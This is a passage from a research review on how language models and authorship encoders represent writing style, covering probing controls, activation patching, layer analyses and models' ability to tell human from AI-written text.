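A control task for style would give each author a random label and test the probe on new texts by the same authors. Suppose a probe is 90% accurate on formality and 85% accurate on this control. Its selectivity, the difference between the two, is only 5 points, so it may be detecting author identity more than formality. Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes were more selective than small neural networks at similar accuracy on part-of-speech tagging, which is a good reason to keep probes simple.

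A plain word-frequency classifier is the control that most often changes conclusions. On chat messages cut to 25 words, Laubrock's probes separated human from AI text with a median d′ of 1.35. The word-frequency classifier reached 1.73, and a probe on the average input vector, before any layer had processed the text, reached 1.48. On newspaper segments and textbook summaries, the word-frequency classifier had an AUC of at least 0.99. The activations contained the information, but so did the words, and the probes provided no evidence that the model had computed anything further.

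Style features need the same comparison. Kulumba and colleagues trained regression probes on 10,000 passages and tested them on 2,000 others. At the best layer of each encoder, R² was about 0.58 for average word length and 0.50 for the rate of "the". A one-line program can count "the" exactly. The probes show that the network's averaged vectors retain some of this information, which is useful to know before asking whether later steps use it, but they don't show that the network is good at stylometry.

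### What a network trained on Latin authors represents

Setzu, Corbara and colleagues (2023), in *Explainable Authorship Identification in Cultural Heritage Applications*, wanted to give scholars a way to check what an authorship classifier relies on. They divided works by five medieval writers, including Dante and Boccaccio, into 2,729 segments of ten sentences and trained a Latin encoder to name the author. It was right 97.8% of the time, compared with 98.9% for a simpler classifier that used two- and three-letter sequences.

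They then trained logistic regression probes on the encoder's internal representation of each segment. The table gives the probes' F1 scores, where 1 is perfect. F1 combines the share of a probe's positive answers that are correct with the share of true cases it finds.

| Property | What the probe had to predict | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Syntax | Whether a sequence of five parts of speech occurs | 0.84–0.90 |
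| Metre | Whether a sequence of long and short syllables occurs | 0.6–0.7 |
| Word lengths | Which of six clusters the segment belongs to | 0.49 |
| Function words | Which of six clusters the segment belongs to | 0.62 |
| Genre | Whether the segment is from the letters or the literary works | 0.98 |

Setzu and colleagues concluded that the encoder probably learns from syntax and has some knowledge of syllable length, but does not seem to encode word lengths. The scores don't support that ranking, because the tasks differ in difficulty. Random guessing among six equal-sized clusters would be right 17% of the time, so 0.49 is well above chance. For a sequence missing from 90% of segments, a probe that always answered "absent" would have an F1 of about 0.85 if each class is weighted by its frequency. Comparing each score with a baseline, either from shuffled labels or from always giving the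 most common answer, would make the five results comparable.

More seriously, the probes may be detecting the author's identity. Setzu and colleagues picked the part-of-speech and syllable sequences that best distinguished the five authors, so a probe could predict those sequences better than chance even if the encoder represented only who wrote each segment. The genre probe has the same weakness, because three of the five authors appear in only one of the two collections. Training and testing the probe within a single author's work would remove this problem. Holding out whole works would also help, since the random split put segments of the same work in both the training and test sets. The genre result is still a useful warning, as Setzu and colleagues point out, that the encoder could be using genre to identify authors.

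### Describing an authorship embedding in words

A probe can find only the properties that a researcher thinks to test. In *Latent Space Interpretation for Stylistic Analysis and Explainable Authorship Attribution*, Alshomary, Ri and colleagues (2024) instead started from groups of similar authors in an authorship embedding and used a language model to describe what each group's texts had in common.

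The training data consists of 15,822 online forum documents by 4,142 authors. The method averages the embeddings of each author's documents, clusters the authors, and uses the centre of each cluster as a reference point. Llama 3 8B describes the style of every document, and GPT-3.5 shortens the descriptions. Merging similar ones leaves 1,470 features, such as "passive voice". Each cluster's description lists the features that are unusually common in its documents. To explain a new document, the method finds the nearest clusters and returns their features.

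To test this, the researchers first replaced each document's embedding with its similarities to the cluster centres, then checked whether pairs of documents that had been close together stayed close. The correlation between the old and new similarity scores was 0.79, compared with 0.23 to 0.56 for reference points built from existing lists of style features. This is good evidence that the clusters preserve the layout of the embedding, but it doesn't test the descriptions, because the calculation doesn't use them.

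The evidence for the descriptions comes from human judgments and is weaker. Three annotators rated how often features appeared in 40 new documents, from 1 (absent) to 3 (frequent). Features from the nearest cluster averaged 2.41, compared with 2.10 for those from the least similar cluster, and had the higher average for 72% of the documents. In another test, four people picked which of three texts had the same author as a query text. On questions that the embedding had answered correctly, their average accuracy rose from 57% without the descriptions to 77% with them. Each person answered only 20 questions, so a few answers could account for much of the gain. On questions that the embedding had got wrong, they failed with or without the descriptions.

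Alshomary, Ri and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test whether the descriptions give the real reasons for the embedding's scores. Some of the features, such as "mathematical equations", are closer to topic than to style. Distances between authors in the embedding correlated more strongly with differences in described style than with differences in topic, but a style list that includes equations will also reflect some differences in topic.

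Masking content words gives a cleaner test of whether embeddings capture style. *Can Authorship Representation Learning Capture Stylistic Features?* (2023) trains embeddings on text with varying shares of the content words hidden and compares them with an embedding trained on the full text. According to the survey *Authorship identification under domain shift*, the findings show that such embeddings capture style only loosely. The survey also describes an encoder for Amazon reviews whose F1 fell only from 0.831 to 0.786 after retraining on text with the content masked. This shows that an encoder can perform well when it has to rely on style, but one with access to the content may still use it.

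### Is a probe reading one person's style?

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) made the most direct attempt to find individual style in a chatbot's activations. Their paper, *Personalized Text Generation with Contrastive Activation Steering*, is mainly about steering a model toward a user's style. They used Llama 2 7B and three collections of short texts: news headlines, academic paper titles, and tweets. For each user, they trained a logistic regression probe on the last token's vector to separate the user's real texts from texts that a language model, normally GPT-3.5, had written for the same inputs. For example, a real headline was paired with an AI headline for the same article.

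The AUC, averaged over users, was above 0.85 at every layer and rose with depth. Zhang and colleagues concluded that the whole network robustly encodes user-specific style, and that this style becomes easier to separate in later layers.

The pairing controls for topic well, but every positive example is human-written and every negative example is AI-generated, so a probe that had learned only to detect human writing would score just as well. *SV-Detect* (2026) shows how close that task is to capturing one user's style. It builds an AI-text detector from the average difference between human and AI activations, from logistic regression, or from the main axis along which paired texts differ. Zhang and colleagues offer the same three options for computing a user's style vector, except that their human texts all come from one user.

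An AUC of 0.85 is also not high for telling human from AI text. It corresponds to a d′ of about 1.47, and Laubrock got 1.48 on 25-word messages using input vectors that no layer had processed. The languages and texts differ, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that simple cues might be enough to reach this score.

The last token may provide one of those cues. Zhang and colleagues found a cluster of users whose headlines often end with a note in brackets, such as "(PHOTOS)". If the AI headlines rarely end that way, a probe can use the closing bracket to tell them apart from the users' headlines. Since several users share the habit, it may also be a website's house style.

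Sample size is also a concern, because users in the tweet collection had only about 18 past tweets on average. A typical probe would therefore have had around 36 examples for 4,096 activations. Zhang and colleagues do not describe a held-out set, shuffled labels or a word-count baseline for this experiment. Without those, an AUC of 0.85 for such a user is hard to interpret.

Testing each probe on other people's writing would show what it has learned. The table shows the expected results for a probe trained to distinguish user A's texts from AI text and then tested on new texts by A and by another user, B.

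| Test for A's probe | If it detects human writing | If it detects A's style |
|---|---|---|
| A's texts against AI texts | High AUC | High AUC |
| B's texts against AI texts | High AUC | AUC near 0.5 |
| A's texts against B's texts on the same topics | AUC near 0.5 | High AUC |

Zhang and colleagues report only the first row, where the two explanations predict the same result. The third row is the most informative, and a researcher could also train a fresh probe on that comparison. Ideally, A and B would write from the same prompts, as in the TruesightBench proposal. A real probe's results would probably fall between the two explanations' predictions. Subtracting the average direction across all users would then remove most of what is common to human writing, and the researcher could test what remains.

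All of these texts should be of one genre. Otherwise, if A's probe failed on B's texts, the change of genre could be the reason. When Laubrock took probes trained on newspaper text to distinguish human from AI writing and applied them to chat messages, the Gemma and Qwen probes ranked the messages in the wrong order, with a median d′ of about −0.5.

### How the results vary with depth

*Layered Insights* tests whether early layers contain information about authorship that the last layer lacks. LUAR, the authorship embedding trained on Reddit users, takes its output from the last of six layers. Alshomary and colleagues added a separate output to the input vectors and to each of the six layers, and trained all seven outputs at once with the contrastive loss. The new model compares two authors by combining the seven similarity scores.

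The table shows how often each method ranked the right author in its top eight, as a percentage. The last column is a word-count baseline.

| Trained on | Tested on | All layers | Last layer (LUAR) | Word counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit | Reddit | 67.9 | 69.7 | 10.3 |
| Reddit | Amazon | 72.6 | 71.8 | 43.7 |
| Reddit | Fan fiction | 43.3 | 42.5 | 25.2 |
| Amazon | Reddit | 26.9 | 22.7 | 7.7 |
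| Amazon | Amazon | 84.7 | 82.5 | 31.6 |
| Amazon | Fan fiction | 39.2 | 34.6 | 26.0 |
| Fan fiction | Reddit | 21.1 | 14.6 | 7.0 |
| Fan fiction | Amazon | 56.7 | 37.1 | 21.5 |
| Fan fiction | Fan fiction | 51.8 | 55.4 | 31.4 |

Using all the layers helped in every test on a kind of text the model hadn't been trained on, by less than a point for the model trained on Reddit and by nearly 20 points for the model trained on fan fiction and tested on Amazon. On the kind of text the model had been trained on, it helped in one test and hurt in two. Both encoders easily beat word counts, unlike Laubrock's probes. Picking one author out of thousands leaves much more room for improvement than telling human from AI text.

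Combining seven scores might help even if they all came from the last layer, which *Layered Insights* doesn't test. But removing layers one at a time provides some evidence that depth matters. For the model trained on fan fiction, removing the input vectors or any of the first three layers made it worse on Reddit and Amazon but better on fan fiction. Only the last three layers helped on fan fiction. Early layers therefore seem to hold cues that carry over between genres, while later ones adapt to the training material. These results come from an encoder trained to expose authorship at every layer, and an ordinary chatbot may be organised differently.

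Probing studies of other models have produced different results about where style is easiest to read. *It's How You Ask* (2026), a study of gender-associated language, probed Llama 3.2 3B to identify which of two dialects a text used. *AdaptiveK* (2025) predicted text complexity from Gemma 2 2B's activations.

| Study | Model | Property | Result by layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kulumba and colleagues | Small encoders | Word length, punctuation, function words | Readable at every layer |
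| *Layered Insights* | Small encoder, before authorship training | Syntax, word forms, meaning, discourse | Best at layer 3 of 6 |
| *It's How You Ask* | Llama 3.2 3B | Dialect | Best at layer 5 of 28 (98.8% accuracy) |
| *AdaptiveK* | Gemma 2 2B | Complexity | Correlation of 0.77 at layer 4, peaking at 0.81 at layer 22 of 26 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Llama 2 7B | One user's texts or AI text | AUC above 0.85 throughout, rising with depth |

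The studies agree that information related to style is available early and that much of it lasts through the network. They don't share a best layer, partly because their labels differ. A dialect identifiable from a few words can be easy to detect near the input, while complexity depends on how a whole sentence fits together. The differences between layers can also be small. *AdaptiveK*'s correlation rises by only 0.05 over 18 layers, so the layer with the top score may not be much better than its neighbours.

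The choice of vector can by itself produce a trend across layers. Kulumba and colleagues averaged over tokens, so word counts were available from the first layer. Zhang and colleagues used the last token, which gathers information from the rest of the text through attention. We would therefore expect their probe to improve with depth even if the model never refines its representation of style. Running both kinds of probe on the same model and texts could separate the two effects. If only the last-token probe improves with depth, the later layers are probably moving information about style to the end of the text rather than computing anything new about it.

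## Testing whether a model uses the style information it holds

A probe can show that activations contain information about style, but the model may not use that information. Suppose a text's activations were two numbers, 2 for formality and 3 for topic, and the model computed its answer by multiplying formality by 0 and topic by 1, then adding the results. The answer would be 3 however formal the text was, even though a probe could recover its formality perfectly.

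This can easily happen in a real model, where a probe may find the rate of "the" because the words are still in the residual stream. Later layers can also suppress information that earlier ones supplied. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) describes this pattern in language models that count the letters in a word. To find out whether a model uses a feature, researchers have to change the activations and see whether the output changes.

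### Activation patching

Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, define the technique as overwriting some of a model's activations with ones saved from a run on a different input. It takes three runs:

1. In the clean run, the model processes a text that gives the result of interest, and the researcher saves its activations.
2. In the corrupted run, the model processes a different text that gives a different result.
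3. In the patched run, the model processes the corrupted text again, but the researcher replaces some activations with those from the clean run.

If the output moves back towards the clean result, the replaced activations carry information that affects the output. For example, the clean text could be a passage by Hamilton, the corrupted text a passage by Madison on the same subject, and the output the probability that the next word is "upon". Patching also works on an authorship encoder, which returns a similarity score instead of a next word. *Axiomatic Causal Interventions for Reverse Engineering Relevance Computation in Neural Retrieval Models* (2024) adapted patching to search models, which also return a score, used to rank texts.

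One way to measure the effect is percentage recovery, the share of the gap between the corrupted and clean scores that the patch closes:

$$r=\frac{s_{\text{patched}}-s_{\text{corrupt}}}{s_{\text{clean}}-s_{\text{corrupt}}}$$

Suppose an encoder gives an anchor passage and another passage by the same author a score of 0.70. Corrupting the second passage lowers the score to 0.50, and patching raises it to 0.64. Patching has recovered 0.14 of the 0.20 lost, or 70%. This measure becomes unstable when the clean and corrupted scores are close. If they were 0.51 and 0.50, a patched score of 0.54 would count as 400% recovery. Recovery can also be negative, when patching lowers the score further.

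Rank recovery avoids this instability because it depends only on whether the patched run puts the passages in the right order. If a passage by a different author scores 0.60, the patched score of 0.64 restores the correct order. A patch that does so for 40 of 50 triplets has a rank recovery of 0.8. How far the score moved does not affect the result, so a patched score of 0.61 counts the same as one of 0.70.

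If the clean and corrupted texts differ in both author and topic, a patch can restore the score by restoring the topic, so the experiment doesn't isolate style. Putting clean activations into a corrupted run tests whether they are enough to restore the result. To test whether the model needs them, the researcher puts corrupted activations into a clean run and checks whether the result disappears.

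### One encoder, three ways to score similarity

Kulumba and colleagues, whose style probes gave such similar results across encoders, used patching to ask why those encoders performed so differently. They started with ModernBERT, an encoder with 22 layers, and trained three copies on the same passages from academic papers, with the same contrastive loss. The copies differ in how they turn the token vectors of two passages into one similarity score:

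- Mean pooling averages the token vectors of each passage and takes the cosine similarity of the two averages.
- Late interaction compares every token of the anchor with every token of the other passage, keeps the best match for each anchor token, and adds up those similarities.
- Pair matching (the researchers call it patch-level late interaction, which has nothing to do with activation patching) first averages neighbouring tokens in pairs, then matches the pairs in the same way.

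Averaging over tokens loses information. If half of a passage's tokens score +1 along some direction and half score −1, the average is 0, the same as for a passage in which every token scores 0. Late interaction can distinguish these two passages.

The table compares the three copies. Recall@20 is the share of anchors for which the right passage appears in the top twenty results.

| Scoring rule | Recall@20 | Best R² for word length | Best R² for the rate of "the" | First layer with rank recovery above 0.75 |
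|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean pooling | 0.121 | 0.575 | 0.496 | 10 |
| Late interaction | 0.485 | 0.580 | 0.496 | 16 |
| Pair matching | 0.497 | 0.579 | 0.496 | 15 |

The probes found almost the same features in every copy, at the same layers, so these features cannot explain a fourfold difference in recall. Authorship training did not create them either, since E5, the off-the-shelf encoder, reached 0.576 for word length. Kulumba and colleagues conclude that the difference comes from how the scoring rule uses the activations, not from what the encoder has learned.

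The first half of that conclusion is well supported, at least for the features Kulumba and colleagues probed, but the second half conflicts with a result in their earlier paper on the corpus. There, they took the encoder trained with mean pooling and scored its token vectors with late interaction. Recall rose from 0.121 to 0.147, only about 7% of the way to the roughly 0.485 expected if the readout were the whole problem. With ten-sentence passages, the same change in scoring raised recall from 0.246 to 0.287, while the encoder trained with late interaction scored 0.740.

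Most of the benefit of late interaction therefore comes from training with it, which must change the activations in ways the probes did not detect. This is plausible because word length and punctuation rates are crude summaries of a passage, and some combination of features that nobody probed for could identify its author. Kulumba and colleagues acknowledge that their probes do not show that the encoders' full representations are equivalent.

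### The gradient explanation

Training adjusts a network using gradients, which indicate in what direction and by how much to change each number to reduce the loss most. Kulumba and colleagues argue that the scoring rules send different gradients back into the encoder, and that this determines the depth at which the encoder combines evidence about authorship.

With mean pooling, the score depends on a passage's $S$ token vectors $h_j$ only through their average $\bar h$, so the gradient for each token is

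$$\frac{\partial s}{\partial h_j}=\frac{1}{S}\,\frac{\partial s}{\partial \bar h}$$

The right-hand side does not depend on $j$, so every token in a 130-token passage gets the same small push, whether it is an informative word like "upon" or an uninformative one like "the".

With late interaction, the score is a sum of best matches. If $a_i$ is the vector of anchor token $i$, and $m(i)$ is the token in the other passage that matches it best, then

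$$s=\sum_i \cos(a_i,h_{m(i)}),\qquad \frac{\partial s}{\partial h_j}=\sum_{i:\,m(i)=j}\frac{\partial \cos(a_i,h_j)}{\partial h_j}$$

A token in the other passage gets a push only if it is the best match for at least one anchor token, and the push depends on which anchor tokens those are. Pair matching combines the two patterns, because only selected pairs get a push, and both tokens in a pair get the same one.

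Kulumba and colleagues reason that a uniform gradient across all tokens encourages the encoder to assemble its evidence early, since the evidence has to survive averaging, while a selective gradient lets individual tokens keep distinct information until later layers. This fits their results, but the equations describe the gradient at the encoder's output and do not predict any particular depth. As the gradient passes back through the attention layers, it spreads from each token to all the tokens that it drew information from, so the gradients under late interaction may no longer be sparse a few layers down.

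Besides their scoring rules, the three copies differed in how strongly training focused on the closest negatives, even though all used a temperature of 0.5 in the contrastive loss. Kulumba and colleagues chose that value because late-interaction scores are large; search systems usually use 0.05 to 0.1. The same temperature has very different effects because a cosine similarity cannot exceed 1, while late interaction adds up one similarity for each anchor token. Suppose one negative is more similar to the anchor than another by 0.02, either in the cosine of the averages or in the average match per token. With mean pooling, training pushes the closer negative away $e^{0.02/0.5}$ = 1.04 times as hard as the other. With late interaction and 130 tokens, the scores differ by 2.6, and the ratio is $e^{2.6/0.5}$, or about 180.

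Late interaction therefore concentrated on the hardest negatives, while mean pooling gave nearly all of them equal weight. Since the hardest negatives are often passages on the anchor's own topic, this could have greatly affected what the encoders learned. It might also explain why the copy trained with mean pooling did worse than E5, which had a recall of 0.167 without any authorship training. Tuning the temperature separately for each scoring rule would show how much of the fourfold gap remains.

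### How the pattern changes during training

Kulumba and colleagues repeated the patching at eight points in training, using triplets in which the negative came from an entirely different team. With mean pooling, recovery first appeared in the top layers and then spread downwards. It rose sharply at layer 15 by step 3,000, at layer 13 by step 10,000 and at layer 9 by the end of training. They suggest that training first adjusts the layers nearest the score and then makes use of earlier ones.

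With late interaction, recovery spiked at layers 5 to 10 around step 1,500. By step 5,000 the spike had gone, and recovery was concentrated from layer 19 upwards. The paper suggests that the encoder began by matching identical words, which early layers can do, and stopped doing so when this no longer worked on harder negatives. If so, an encoder whose training stops early might depend more on shared vocabulary. Checking whether the model at step 1,500 makes the same mistakes as BM25, the keyword-search formula, could test this explanation.

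Pair matching had no early spike. Its recovery emerged gradually in the upper layers, with a smaller rise at layers 10 to 15 by the end. All these curves show average percentage recovery, because rank recovery was too coarse to track gradual change. Some of their extreme values come from the instability described above.

The curve for mean pooling moved down four layers between step 10,000 and the end of training. Each copy made only one pass through the data, so the curve might have moved further with more training. The six-layer gap between mean pooling and late interaction could therefore be partly due to when training stopped.

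### What the layer numbers mean

In the fully trained encoders, rank recovery for mean pooling crosses 0.5 at about layer 9 and is nearly perfect by layer 13. For late interaction, it is 0.3 to 0.4 between layers 3 and 12, crosses 0.5 at about layer 15 and reaches 0.9 by layer 20. Kulumba and colleagues call the first layer where rank recovery exceeds 0.75 the consolidation point, and interpret it as the point where the encoder has combined its evidence about authorship.

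The experiment is described as restoring the clean activations at one layer. If that means the whole residual stream, these curves are impossible. Each layer of a transformer works only from the stream it receives. If a patch replaces the stream after layer 3 for every token, layer 4 receives exactly what it received in the clean run, and so does every layer after it. The patched score must then equal the clean score, so recovery must be complete at every layer, whatever the model has learned. For this reason, *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) calls patching at all positions uninformative and patches a single token position.

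*Refit the Probe* (2026) patched one position in small networks trained on formal tasks, such as deciding whether a count is odd or even. Recovery after the final layer had to be 100%, and it was, which confirmed that the code worked. Patching one layer earlier was more informative, because the last layer could still use corrupted activations from every other position. Recovery there was 97.5% on the odd-or-even task.

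Since recovery was poor in the early layers, Kulumba and colleagues must have replaced less than the whole stream. Their description does not settle what they replaced, and neither does the model card for the released mean-pooling encoder, *deep-stylometry-modernbert-mean*, which does not cover the patching experiment. At least three experiments could produce curves that rise with depth:

| What the patch replaced | What high recovery at layer 10 would mean |
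|---|---|
| Only what layer 10 adds to the stream | Layer 10 itself supplies much of the evidence |
| The whole stream, but only for some tokens | The evidence has reached those tokens by layer 10 |
| The vectors given to the scoring rule, skipping the later layers | The activations at layer 10 are already in a form that the scoring rule can use |

Only the first would locate the layer where the model uses style information. The third would be closer to a probe that uses the scoring rule instead of a trained classifier.

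The difference between the encoders is better supported than the layer numbers, because all three presumably went through the same procedure and their order was the same in all three groups of triplets. But the scoring rules may react differently to a mixture of clean and corrupted activations. If a patch restores half the tokens, an average moves about halfway, while late interaction may still take its best matches from the corrupted half. Some of the six-layer gap could therefore come from the scoring rules rather than from what the encoders learned.

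A second measure has a similar problem. Kulumba and colleagues recorded how much the score changed when they restored each layer. It changed about ten times as much with late interaction as with mean pooling, which they attribute to how heavily averaging compresses a passage. However, a late-interaction score is a sum over many tokens, so we should expect larger changes unless they rescaled it.

There is also some doubt about which model they patched. The figures label the mean-pooling encoder "layerwise", the name of a variant that Kulumba and colleagues trained for the earlier paper but dropped before the final tests. If they patched that variant, the recall of 0.121 comes from a different encoder.

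Someone repeating the study could resolve most of these questions with little extra work. Replacing the whole stream should give complete recovery at every layer, and anything less would reveal a mistake. Patching one layer's addition, or one group of tokens, would then give results with a clear meaning. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) used this kind of patching on GPT-2 Small, an early generative model, with 30 pairs of sentences in which the model has to choose between two names. It patched one layer and one token position at a time, then patched attention heads, the units that decide which earlier tokens to draw on. Three heads in layers 9 and 10 were responsible for most of the positive recovery, and another head in layer 10 had strongly negative recovery.

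The sample is also small, with 148 triplets in three groups. Errors by the encoders left only 28 to 33 usable triplets in the group where the two teams shared a member. With 30 triplets, a rank recovery of 0.75 has a margin of error of about 0.15. Kulumba and colleagues consider the sample large enough to establish a six-layer gap but not to separate late interaction from pair matching, and that seems right. They tested only ModernBERT and expect the exact layers to shift in other encoders. Many of the labels are teams of scientists, so the layer numbers may not hold for the style of one person.

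### Heads and neurons in generative models

Very little causal work has examined style inside generative models, the models that can name an author. Nobody appears to have published a patching experiment that traces one person's style to particular attention heads or neurons (units in the feed-forward layers).

*Atomic Literary Styling* (Enkhbayar, 2025) comes closest to testing whether a model uses the style information it holds. The study ran GPT-2 Medium (355 million parameters) on Herman Melville's story *Bartleby, the Scrivener* and on an imitation by GPT-4, then looked for neurons in the last eight layers whose average activation differed between the two texts. Some of the strongest neurons responded to short words such as "said" and "took", and others to commas and conjunctions between clauses.

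Enkhbayar then had the model continue three sentences from the story with some of these neurons set to zero. Zeroing 50 neurons in one layer raised the style score from 0.793 to 0.997. The score should have dropped if the model used those neurons to write like Melville. Enkhbayar concludes that neurons that respond to a style in existing text may interfere with producing it.

That could be true, but the experiment is weak evidence for it. Removing one or five neurons made the score worse, and so did removing neurons from four layers, so the results may be mostly noise from three short, randomly sampled continuations. The study doesn't report removing 50 random neurons, which is the obvious baseline. Amplifying neurons that responded more strongly to Melville also made the punctuation more like his, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that they interfere. The reported effect sizes are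 inconsistent, with a maximum of 1.4 in the text and 3.12 in a table. The unmodified model also continued one prompt with several phrases from the story itself, so the score partly measured memorization. And since the comparison text was AI-generated, the neurons may distinguish human from AI writing, the same problem that affected the probes of Zhang and colleagues.

*Do Syntax Heads Influence Model Behavior?* (2026) has a better design, though it studies grammar rather than style. Earlier research found attention heads in GPT-2 that consistently attend from a verb to its subject, which suggests the model uses them to choose the right words. The researchers intervene on those heads and measure the effect on next-word predictions, then do the same with other heads for comparison. Without that comparison, a change in the output might only mean that damaging any head disrupts the model.

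*Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons* (2025) identifies attention heads in GPT-2 Small that spread their attention widely and together summarise the surrounding text. It also finds first-layer neurons that respond to broad properties of that text. The paper mentions writing style as one property that models might represent in this way, so these heads seem a sensible place to look for style information and test whether the model uses it.

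Researchers can also change the text instead of the activations. Hicke tested whether language models could recognise the author and genre of passages from literary novels, then disrupted the syntax of the input to see which stylistic features one of the better models relied on. Some models depended more on memorised text, and others on author or genre characteristics they had learned in further training. Changing the input shows which features of a text affect the model's answer, but not which parts of the network use them.

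A researcher could look for those parts by taking a passage from each of two authors who have written on the same prompts, and patching one head at a time between the passages. They would then measure changes in the probability of words that the two authors use at different rates, as Hamilton and Madison did with "upon". A head that shifts the probabilities of many such words towards one author's usage, on topics not used to choose the head, would be a good candidate for carrying that author's style. If it had just as much effect for other authors with similar habits, it would be carrying a style feature that many people share.

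## Recognising AI text and a model's own text

Nobody has traced one person's style through a chatbot, but researchers have studied in much more detail the simpler question of whether a person or a language model wrote a text. Because they know the correct answer for every text and can ask the model they are studying the same question, they can compare what its activations contain with what it answers.

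### Good probes, poor answers

Laubrock made this comparison on three collections of German texts. The first has 300 chat messages, each cut to 25 words. Psychology students wrote 61 of them, and Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 wrote the rest on the same topics, with instructions to sound like someone in a private group chat. The second has 103 segments of newspaper articles, 38 by a local journalist and 65 by GPT-5.4. The third pairs 119 summaries from textbooks with ChatGPT's summaries of the same chapters.

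Six open models with 4 to 12 billion parameters read each text, followed by a question in German asking whether a human or an AI had written it. Laubrock scored the answer by the probabilities the model gave to the two possible words:

$$\text{score}=\ln P(\text{"AI"})-\ln P(\text{"human"})$$

This works like a confidence rating, so the d′ of the answers can be compared with that of a probe. Laubrock tested a base version and a post-trained version of each model. The base version was trained only to predict text. The post-trained version was further trained as an assistant, first on example conversations (supervised fine-tuning) and then, in most cases, on feedback about its answers.

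The table gives the median d′ of the probes and the average d′ of the six models' answers to the same plain prompt.

| Texts | Probes | Answers, base models | Answers after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat messages | 1.35 | −0.27 | −0.47 |
| Newspaper segments | 2.66 | 0.11 | −0.29 |
| Textbook summaries | 3.70 | 0.42 | 0.01 |

A d′ of 3.70 means the probes almost never confused a human summary with an AI one, yet the post-trained models' answers were on average no better than guessing. Individual models varied widely. The base version of Gemma 3 12B reached a d′ of 1.64 on the summaries, while the post-trained Qwen3 8B fell to −1.01 on the newspaper segments. That corresponds to an AUC of 0.24, so Qwen3 mostly gave human segments higher "AI" scores than AI segments.

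Plain word counts separated the texts at least as well as the probes did, so a lack of clues can't explain the models' poor answers. The information the models failed to use was therefore ordinary regularities of vocabulary and style rather than some deeper knowledge of authorship.

### How a judgment falls below chance

A bias towards answering "human" can give a model poor accuracy, but it cannot by itself push the model's d′ below zero. If a model scores human messages at −2 and AI messages at −1, it answers "human" every time, but its d′ is positive because the AI messages still score higher. Adding the same amount to every score would change the answers but not the order.

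A negative d′ means that the scores are in the wrong order, as they would be if human messages scored −1 and AI messages −2. The one-word answers might not reveal this reversal, because in 23 of Laubrock's 36 combinations of model version and text collection, the model gave the same answer to more than 95% of the texts.

A model can get the order wrong if it relies on a clue that means the opposite in the texts it is judging. Laubrock measured 34 properties of the chat messages and compared how they related to who wrote the messages and to the models' answers. Most of the post-trained models treated long words, adjectives, nouns and hard-to-read text as signs of AI, but the students' messages had more long words and adjectives, and the AI messages had more verbs and a more varied vocabulary. Laubrock suggests that the models may have picked up an outdated picture of AI writing as formal and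 impersonal. These correlations don't establish which properties the models used.

A probe can fail in the same way, which is why the probes trained on newspaper text ranked the chat messages backwards. Training finds whatever separates the two classes in the training texts, but that difference may not hold in other texts. For example, if the AI articles had shorter sentences than the journalist's, a probe would learn that short sentences are a sign of AI. In the chat messages, the AI sentences were longer, so the probe would rank the messages backwards.

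The reversal comes from the texts, not from anything peculiar to the activations. Laubrock trained classifiers on word and letter sequences from a separate news collection, without using a language model, and these classifiers also ranked the chat messages backwards, with a d′ of about −0.5. Probes trained on the chat messages transferred only weakly to the newspaper segments (0.37 to 0.87). The two kinds of text may share some clues, but no single "AI-written" direction worked in both.

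### What post-training changes

Post-training lowered the d′ of the answers in 14 of 18 comparisons, by 0.34 on average (95% confidence interval 0.11 to 0.56). Near chance, a 0.34 drop in d′ lowers AUC by about 0.1. Across three wordings of the prompt, the average drop was 0.29, but only 8 of the 18 comparisons showed a drop with every wording. There is therefore reasonably good evidence for an average effect over these models, but much weaker evidence for an effect in any one model and kind of text.

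For some models, the developers also released copies saved after each stage of training. In most of these models, the drop had already happened by the end of supervised fine-tuning. Laubrock used two of them, Apertus 1.5 8B and OLMo 2 7B, to find where in the network the change was.

The first method was model stitching, which joins the lower layers of one version to the upper layers of another. On the textbook summaries, the Apertus base model had a d′ of 0.43 and the fine-tuned model −0.04. Joining the first 8 of the base model's 32 layers to the remaining layers of the fine-tuned model gave 0.59, and the reverse combination gave −0.50. In OLMo 2, the first 6 fine-tuned layers were enough to produce the whole drop in d′. These results suggest that the important changes are in the early layers, but both Apertus combinations scored outside the range of the two original models, so the joining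 itself must have affected the scores.

The second method was activation patching between versions. Laubrock gave both versions the same prompt and replaced one version's activations with the other's at selected tokens. From layer 14 onwards, replacing the activations for the text made no difference in either model. Replacing those for the question and the cue to answer, which came after the text, transferred much or all of the change. At layer 16, for example, this raised the fine-tuned Apertus from −0.04 to 0.41.

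Replacing the whole residual stream would have guaranteed the result, but Laubrock replaced it at only some of the tokens. Still, by layer 14 the later tokens have already drawn information from the text. The experiment locates the difference between the versions at layer 14, but the difference may have arisen earlier. In the lower layers of Apertus, the activations for the text carried part of the difference.

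The probe results were similar. A probe trained on one version worked almost as well on the other at the tokens of the text, but its d′ fell by 0.7 to 1.9 at the last token in the upper layers. For the newspaper segments and summaries, most probes on the text tokens already had the maximum score, so only the chat messages are a real test of whether the representation of the text survived. The largest loss at the text tokens of those messages was 0.16.

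Post-training can also improve how well a model's answers reflect the information in its representations. Laubrock asked the same models whether statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China" were true. Probes separated true statements from false ones perfectly in every base model, but the Apertus base model called false statements true more often than true ones (d′ = −0.88). A probe trained on statements without "not" also ranked the negated statements the wrong way round, which suggests that the model's answers depended on whether the city and country matched, regardless of the negation. After supervised fine-tuning, its answers were perfect too.

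The difference may come from the training data. A keyword search of OLMo 2's fine-tuning data found 2,685 requests to judge whether statements were true or false, but none to judge whether a human or an AI had written a text.

### Training on 2,000 labelled judgments

To test this explanation, Laubrock trained versions of the OLMo 2 base model on 20,000 ordinary conversations, some with about 2,000 added judgments of German news articles. One group learned from correct labels and another from random ones. A third learned from labels that imitated a stereotype by marking the more formal half of the human articles and the more formal half of the AI articles as "AI". A fourth group answered an unrelated question about each article's topic. The table gives d′ for the answers, averaged over three training runs.

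| Added judgments | New articles like those in training | Newspaper segments | Textbook summaries | Chat messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.30 | −0.06 | −0.12 | 0.04 |
| Topic question | 0.04 | −0.19 | −0.03 | 0.04 |
| Random labels | 0.13 | −0.06 | 0.03 | −0.21 |
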